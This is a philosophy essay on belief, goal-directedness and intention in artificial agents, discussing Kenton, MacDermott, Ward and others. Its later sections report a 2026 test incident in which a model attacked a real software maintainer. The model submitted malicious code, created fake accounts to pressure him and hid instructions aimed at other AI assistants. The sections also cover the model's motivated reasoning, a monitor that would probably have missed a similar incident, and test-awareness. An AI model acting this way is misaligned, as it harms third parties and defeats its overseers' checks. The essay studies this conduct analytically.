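In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each raised a problem for defining beliefs by behaviour. People who believe it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and believe umbrellas keep off the rain. Someone who enjoys getting wet may hold the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. So a definition of the belief has to mention desires and other beliefs, and a definition of those desires has to mention beliefs again. If this circle can't be avoided, we can't define beliefs by behaviour alone.

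The usual reply, which David Lewis worked out in detail, is to define all these states together. Suppose a detective says that X stole a key and gave it to Y, who opened a safe while Z kept watch. The detective describes each person partly by their relations to the others, but the story isn't circular, because it picks out whichever three people did those things. Similarly, we can define beliefs and desires as the states that perception affects in certain ways and that combine to produce behaviour.

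This reply works, but it makes the requirements for belief stricter. A belief must be able to combine with different desires, so that the same belief about the rain leads one person to take an umbrella and another to run outside. The sonar robot doesn't meet this requirement, because a quick echo turns its wheels and no separate desire could have made the same echo lead it towards the wall. Millikan's signals that describe and direct at once would fail too. So on Lewis's account, an agent with beliefs and desires still differs from a simpler thing whose behaviour merely serves a purpose.

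Dennett doesn't require separate inner states, because he interprets the whole agent at once. This leaves his account open to an objection Ned Block raised in 1981. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk as well as a person, but he thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Dennett replies that there are far too many possible conversations for anyone ever to build the machine, so anything that really talks this well must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies. This is a good answer to the question of what we should infer from behaviour, perhaps including a language model's, but it doesn't explain what belief is.

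Interpreting the whole agent also works badly when there is little behaviour to interpret. We could explain the walker's sidestep alone by a wish to avoid the bollard and a belief that it was straight ahead, or equally well by a wish to hit the bollard and a belief that it was to the left. What the walker does and says during the rest of the day rules out the second explanation. But the robot only turns away from echoes, so we could say that it wants to avoid walls or to keep its echoes slow, and nothing it does would show which was right.

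## Artificial agents: what may be attributed to them and on what evidence

Watching the sonar robot can't settle what it is trying to do, but researchers can learn more by changing the effect of its turns and seeing whether it behaves differently. Several accounts of artificial agents rely on experiments like this. These accounts try to avoid appealing to beliefs and desires, so they should suit anyone who believes in non-mental intentionality.

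### Changing what turning does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would do nothing different in a wider pipe.

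The original example is a mouse looking for cheese on slippery ice, but the robot works just as well. Suppose its steering obeys 90 per cent of its commands and does the opposite the rest of the time. If the robot commands a turn when there is a wall ahead, it will miss the wall nine times in ten. If somebody then crosses the wires, so that the steering does the opposite of 90 per cent of commands, the robot must command "straight on" to miss the wall equally often.

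A robot with a fixed circuit will keep commanding turns and hit the wall nine times in ten, whereas one that learns from its collisions will change its commands until it misses the wall as often as before. Only the learning robot is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition.

They also have a way to separate goals from means. The learning robot might be trying to stay clear of walls, or only to avoid bumps. To find out, we could replace the wall with a sheet of paper that returns an echo but gives way without a bump, and cross the wires again. If the robot still learns to stay clear, then staying clear is one of its goals. If it doesn't, staying clear was only a means of avoiding bumps.

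For the first test, Kenton and colleagues ask whether the rule a system follows would itself change. The river fails this test because, although it would take a different course if the ground were different, its water would still follow the same rule of flowing downhill.

A thermostat fails the test because it would make a cold room colder if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They say the same of most AI systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, which supports the suspicion that Brooks's robot got its purpose from Brooks.

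The learning robot depends less on its makers. Its collisions change what it does next, just as the sugar solution changed the behavior of the rat that had come to dislike it, so its failures affect the robot itself. But its engineers still decided that a collision should count as a failure.

Kenton and colleagues use some mental vocabulary, though in quotation marks. They write that an agent "expects" its action to have a certain result and would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. Knowledge matters here because no system can adapt to a change it hasn't found out about. A system that doesn't adapt may be indifferent to the result or just uninformed, and we can't tell which from the test alone.

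### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use Dennett's view of belief and desire to define a numerical measure of goal-directedness. They hold that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues that goal. They model the system as an agent that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. They choose the level of skill that best predicts the system's behaviour, then calculate how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

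Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its accuracy, measured as the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves, is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields an accuracy of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

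We can score the robots in the same way. Suppose there is a wall ahead half the time, and the goal is to turn when there is one and go straight when there isn't.

| Robot | Does it adapt when the wires are crossed? | Share of walls it misses, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands a turn only when it hears a quick echo, by a fixed circuit | No | 90%, then 10% | 0.69, then 0.69 |
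| Learns from collisions | Yes | 90%, then 90% once it has learned | 0.69, then 0.69 once it has learned |
| Commands a turn whatever it hears | No | 90%, then 10% | 0, then 0 |

The fixed circuit keeps its top score even when it hits nine walls in ten, because always doing the worst thing is as unlikely to be an accident as always doing the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a system a negative score. But then the robot would count as switching from avoiding walls to seeking them as soon as somebody crossed its wires, although its circuit would be unchanged. Their measure describes a pattern in what a system does in its surroundings, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system would restore that pattern after a disturbance. Kenton and colleagues' question seems closer to what we mean by having a goal.

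Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it, and the measure does reflect this, while success rates do not. MacDermott and colleagues studied ideal agents in a simulated grid that had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the goal was enlarged from one square to four, the agents' scores for pursuing it fell.

The score also depends heavily on which goals we consider. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how far a language model is directed at producing its own text. We have to choose some effect outside the system instead, and if we overlook the one it is pursuing, the score will be too low.

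Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures can't be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Every route is equally useless for getting cheese, so a determined search looks the same as aimless wandering. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so the mouse would score zero however hard it searched. So would the search for a spare key that never existed. Their measure therefore can't detect directedness at something absent, the first of the traditional signs of aboutness.

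Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. Fodor raised the same problem about the frog and the fly.

Both objections are good, but neither shows that goal-directedness depends only on the observer. Once we choose the goals to compare, it is a matter of fact which of them best predicts what the mouse does. We can also run more experiments, such as offering the mouse a different cheese. Some descriptions of the goal may remain equally good after every experiment, but this is also true of many desires we attribute to people.

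Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed another measure in 2025, for language models. They first test what a model can do, then measure how much of that ability it uses when given a goal. In some tasks, a model has to measure blocks and then stack them. If it can do each step well but builds a worse tower than those abilities would allow, it isn't fully directed at the goal. Most of the models they tested fell short in this way. This method avoids mistaking inability for lack of effort, but it only measures how hard a model pursues a goal it has been given, so it can't detect any other goals the model may have.

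Burgess (2025) requires even less of an agent. *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation* treats intentionality as something an observer can measure in any process, "regardless of the source". In a text, for example, phrases score highly if they recur moderately often and took some effort to produce. This may help pick out the themes of a document. But Burgess is willing to call a single atom absorbing light a cognitive agent, and a definition that includes atoms is unlikely to exclude the river.

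### What an agent is trying to bring about

A system can have a goal without intending everything it brings about in pursuing that goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that distinguishes side effects from the outcomes an agent acts to bring about. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, by the agent's own assessment, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

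Suppose that a robot is heading for a wall. It loses 10 points if it hits the wall and 1 point for the time it takes to turn, and its wheels squeak when it turns. If something else guaranteed that there would be no collision, the robot would lose nothing by going straight and would have no reason to turn. So it turns with the intention of avoiding a collision. The squeak is a side effect, because even if something else guaranteed it, the robot would still lose 10 points by going straight and so would still turn.

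This calculation uses the robot's own estimate of what its actions will do. If it mistakes a shadow for a wall, it still turns with the intention of avoiding a collision, even though nothing was there. Ward and colleagues can therefore explain actions directed at absent objects, which MacDermott's score can't. They do this by bringing back something like Davidson's belief and desire, in the form of the agent's model of the world and its utilities (the values it places on outcomes).

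These estimates and values need not be full beliefs and desires. Ward and colleagues want to apply the definition to machine-learning systems and to infer intentions from how a system's behaviour changes when an outcome is guaranteed. But this still requires evidence that the system has such estimates and values, rather than just behaving as if it did. The theorem about general agents partly supports attributing estimates, but it doesn't show that an agent uses the world model we can recover from its behaviour.

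### Degrees of artificial agency

Most philosophers who have tried to say which AI systems are agents now treat agency as a matter of degree or kind. Patrick Butlin starts from how a system learned. In supervised learning, a system learns to match each input with the right output, such as a photograph with its label. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards, and its outputs affect the inputs it receives later. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning makes a system sensitive to what its outputs achieve, and that this sensitivity is enough for minimal agency. If the system also uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead and compare possible actions, he thinks we can reasonably say that it acts for reasons.

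Leonard Dung describes agency with a profile rather than a single scale, covering how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. The sonar robot, which moves about in the world without planning, would have a different profile from a chess program that may plan far ahead but affects nothing outside the game. Such profiles are useful for comparing systems, but they don't show which of these features is responsible for an action being about its object.

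Luciano Floridi goes furthest in separating agency from the mind. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside cause, and can change the rules by which it does so. More recently he has described AI as a new form of agency without intelligence. On this view, the learning robot is an agent whether or not it understands walls. If a model that revises its plans for hours while breaking into a computer network is intelligent by any ordinary standard, that counts against Floridi's description of AI, but it doesn't show that agency requires intelligence.

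In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question from interpretationism, the view, held in one form by Dennett, that an agent's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour. Several interpretations fit a chatbot. It might want to help the user, or it might only want to produce the words most likely to come next. Some behaviour favours one interpretation over the other. For example, if a chatbot corrects a mistake that a typical writer would have repeated, a desire to help explains this better. But interpretation works well only if the behaviour is coherent, and a recent incident shows how incoherent it can be.

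### The attack on a stranger

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models can break into computers. It gave them a simulated network and asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

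In the worst case, the model got stuck and turned to a real software project on the internet. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code, then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that none of this caused real harm.

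The model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was still unsure in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could do no harm.

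With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it about the maintainer, about four additions were enough for it to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This experiment closely resembles the one with the crossed wires. The researchers changed the attack's effect from tricking a character to harming a person and told the model so, but its behaviour stayed the same. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, then, the model's attack didn't depend on whether it would hurt anyone. The model did respond to a direct prohibition most of the time, so the summary could affect what it did.

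### What we can tell from the actions alone

Much of what happened is clear without a theory of the model's mind. The model created the fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, pressured the maintainer to get the code accepted, and tried to get the code accepted to reach the flag. Anscombe found the same order of means and ends in her example of the man at the pump. Ward and colleagues' test gives the same result, because the accounts would have been pointless if the maintainer had been guaranteed to accept the code.

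Agre's account explains why it made no difference that the maintainer was real. The model was dealing with the-person-who-can-accept-my-code, and a real maintainer and a simulated one play the same role in getting the flag. Millikan would look to the training that produced the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusions let them finish the task. If so, on her account the function of that reasoning is to get the task done, whether or not its conclusions are true. They say their evidence for this is indirect, because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

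The phenomenologists' account of bodily coping without thought is less useful here, because the model has no body and writes out long chains of reasoning. Hutto and Myin connect content with social practices, so they would have to decide whether a system that learned from human writing takes part in those practices.

For practical purposes, a description of the actions may be enough. UK AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by keeping to the limits it has been given. By this definition the attack was an alignment failure, whatever the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 was wrong about this in the incident and some models say the same thing even in ordinary use. Someone who reads a model's reasoning can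 also be easier to mislead than someone who looks only at its actions. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### What requires evidence about inner states

The actions alone don't show whether Mythos 5 attacked a real person on purpose. Anscombe's hunter mistook his father for a stag, so he shot his father on purpose only in the sense that he meant to shoot what he was aiming at. If the model took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it made a similar mistake. If it took him for a real person and carried on, it was more like Knobe's chairman, who knew that his programme would harm the environment and didn't care.

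Mythos 5's answers suggest that it knew the maintainer was real, while its attacks suggest that it didn't know or didn't care. It could report this information, but the information didn't guide what it did. The reverse was true of the patient D.F., who could turn a card to fit a slot but couldn't report the slot's angle. If a belief has to be available for many purposes, the model had at most part of a belief that it was attacking a real person.

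The model's reasoning provides more evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. In 90 per cent of its answers to a question about whether the maintainer was real, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent it argued that the date was suspicious because the year was 2026, though that was the correct year. All the bad arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the attack was acceptable.

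Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. The one-sided mistakes are good evidence for this, because a merely careless model should sometimes have erred in the other direction. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the mistakes, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. But the evidence comes from what the models wrote, which may not reflect what made them act. Depending on the model, possible harm was mentioned in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which the model attacked.

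The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models compared answered yes but often attacked anyway. The gap was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

A larger experiment shows why a model's reasons matter even when it does nothing wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, though Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, did so in 8 per cent of runs, its successor Opus 5 in 1 per cent, and two other models in none.

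When Opus 5 held back, it mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. In one run it called such an attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. An observer would have seen no attack in either case, but we should expect the models to behave differently once the obstacles are gone. Davidson makes the same point about Larry, whose trip to the barber looked the same whether he went for a haircut or a soda.

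A model may also hold back because it thinks somebody is testing its behaviour. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models also attacked much less, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because they were better behaved or because they recognised the test.

Experiments could help separate these reasons. Researchers could remove the obstacles, or make a test harder to recognise, and see which models change. They could also look inside the model for a state that represents the maintainer as real, and alter it while the model is working. If this stopped the attacks and also changed the model's answers, that would be good evidence that a single belief guides both. If it changed only the answers, the model's statements would be weak evidence of why it acts. *A Behavioural and Representational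 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes the reconstruction of a model's map of a grid. It shows that researchers can study behaviour and inner states together, though so far in much simpler settings.

### Risky agents without intentions

Courts often have to decide who is responsible before anyone has settled such questions. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. In the United States, for example, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability for harm that would be unlawful if a person caused it deliberately.

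In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare an AI program to an agent that acts on behalf of people, creates risks for others, and has no intentions of its own. They argue that the law should judge what the program does by objective standards. It can require reasonable care, impose liability regardless of fault, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be liable. In a copyright case, for instance, a court could ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of copying, rather than what the program meant to copy.

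The proposal works well for the AISI incident. A court could ask whether it was reasonable to give a model internet access with its safeguards off, and whether Anthropic and AISI should have foreseen what happened. It wouldn't have to decide whether Mythos 5 believed in its "personas". Courts already judge people this way when they ask what a reasonable driver would have done.

Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI programs lack intentions may be false. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the model did intend to get its code accepted, and on Dennett's view it may well have had beliefs and desires. But Ayres and Balkin could give up the premise and keep most of their proposal. Even if a program has intentions, we can't fine it or expect it to compensate anyone, so there is still a reason to hold people and companies to objective standards.

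The proposal still seems to need some evidence about inner states, because what a company should foresee depends on what it knows about its model. A company that knows its model finds excuses for harmful shortcuts should take more precautions than one whose model avoids them because they are wrong, even if neither model has hurt anyone yet. Inner states then matter as evidence of risk, even if no one treats them as evidence of a guilty mind.

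Another objection is that objective standards lose the distinction between deceiving someone deliberately and misleading them by accident. Deliberate deception is usually worse, and the law often punishes it more severely. If a program invents people to put pressure on a stranger, "failure to take reasonable care" seems a weak description of what happened. A supporter of the proposal can reply that we may call the program's conduct deceptive, because its function was to create a false belief, and still penalize the people who were careless. This seems right, though it means that someone may suffer what looks like a deliberate wrong when nobody intended it.

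### Blame and moral status

Attributions that don't mention the mind therefore help us predict what a system will do, especially if we have tested how it responds when its actions have different effects. They also help with design. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a system that recommends things to read or watch for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it has no incentive to manipulate people. But if the designers built that model from data about how people respond to recommendations, a change in how people's opinions shift would change what the system recommends. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though nobody wanted it to and it may have no concept of an opinion.

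Blame requires more, because we blame people for what their actions show about their attitude to others. It therefore matters what they knew and whether they could have responded to a good reason to stop. We don't blame the hunter for murder, because he thought he was shooting at a stag. A robot can score 0.69 for avoiding walls without being able to understand any reason for avoiding them. Mythos 5 is less clear, since it could often explain what was wrong with the attack. But if that understanding never affected its actions, it is doubtful that the model could have acted on it, and blame would be inappropriate. Floridi and Sanders suggested that an artificial agent could be accountable for harm without being responsible for it. We could then correct it, restrict it or switch it off without supposing that it deserved this.

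A thing has moral status if its own interests count morally. On the most common view, a thing has interests only if it can have experiences, such as pain or enjoyment. Measures of goal-directedness do not test for this, and a system could pursue its goals skilfully and feel nothing. Some philosophers think that desires are enough, because it is bad for someone not to get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have argued on similar grounds that some systems built from language models may already have well-being. If desires are enough, it matters whether an AI system really wants what it pursues or whether supposing that it does merely helps us predict its behaviour. Attributing goals to a robot purely to predict its movements gives us no reason to think that interfering with it would wrong it.
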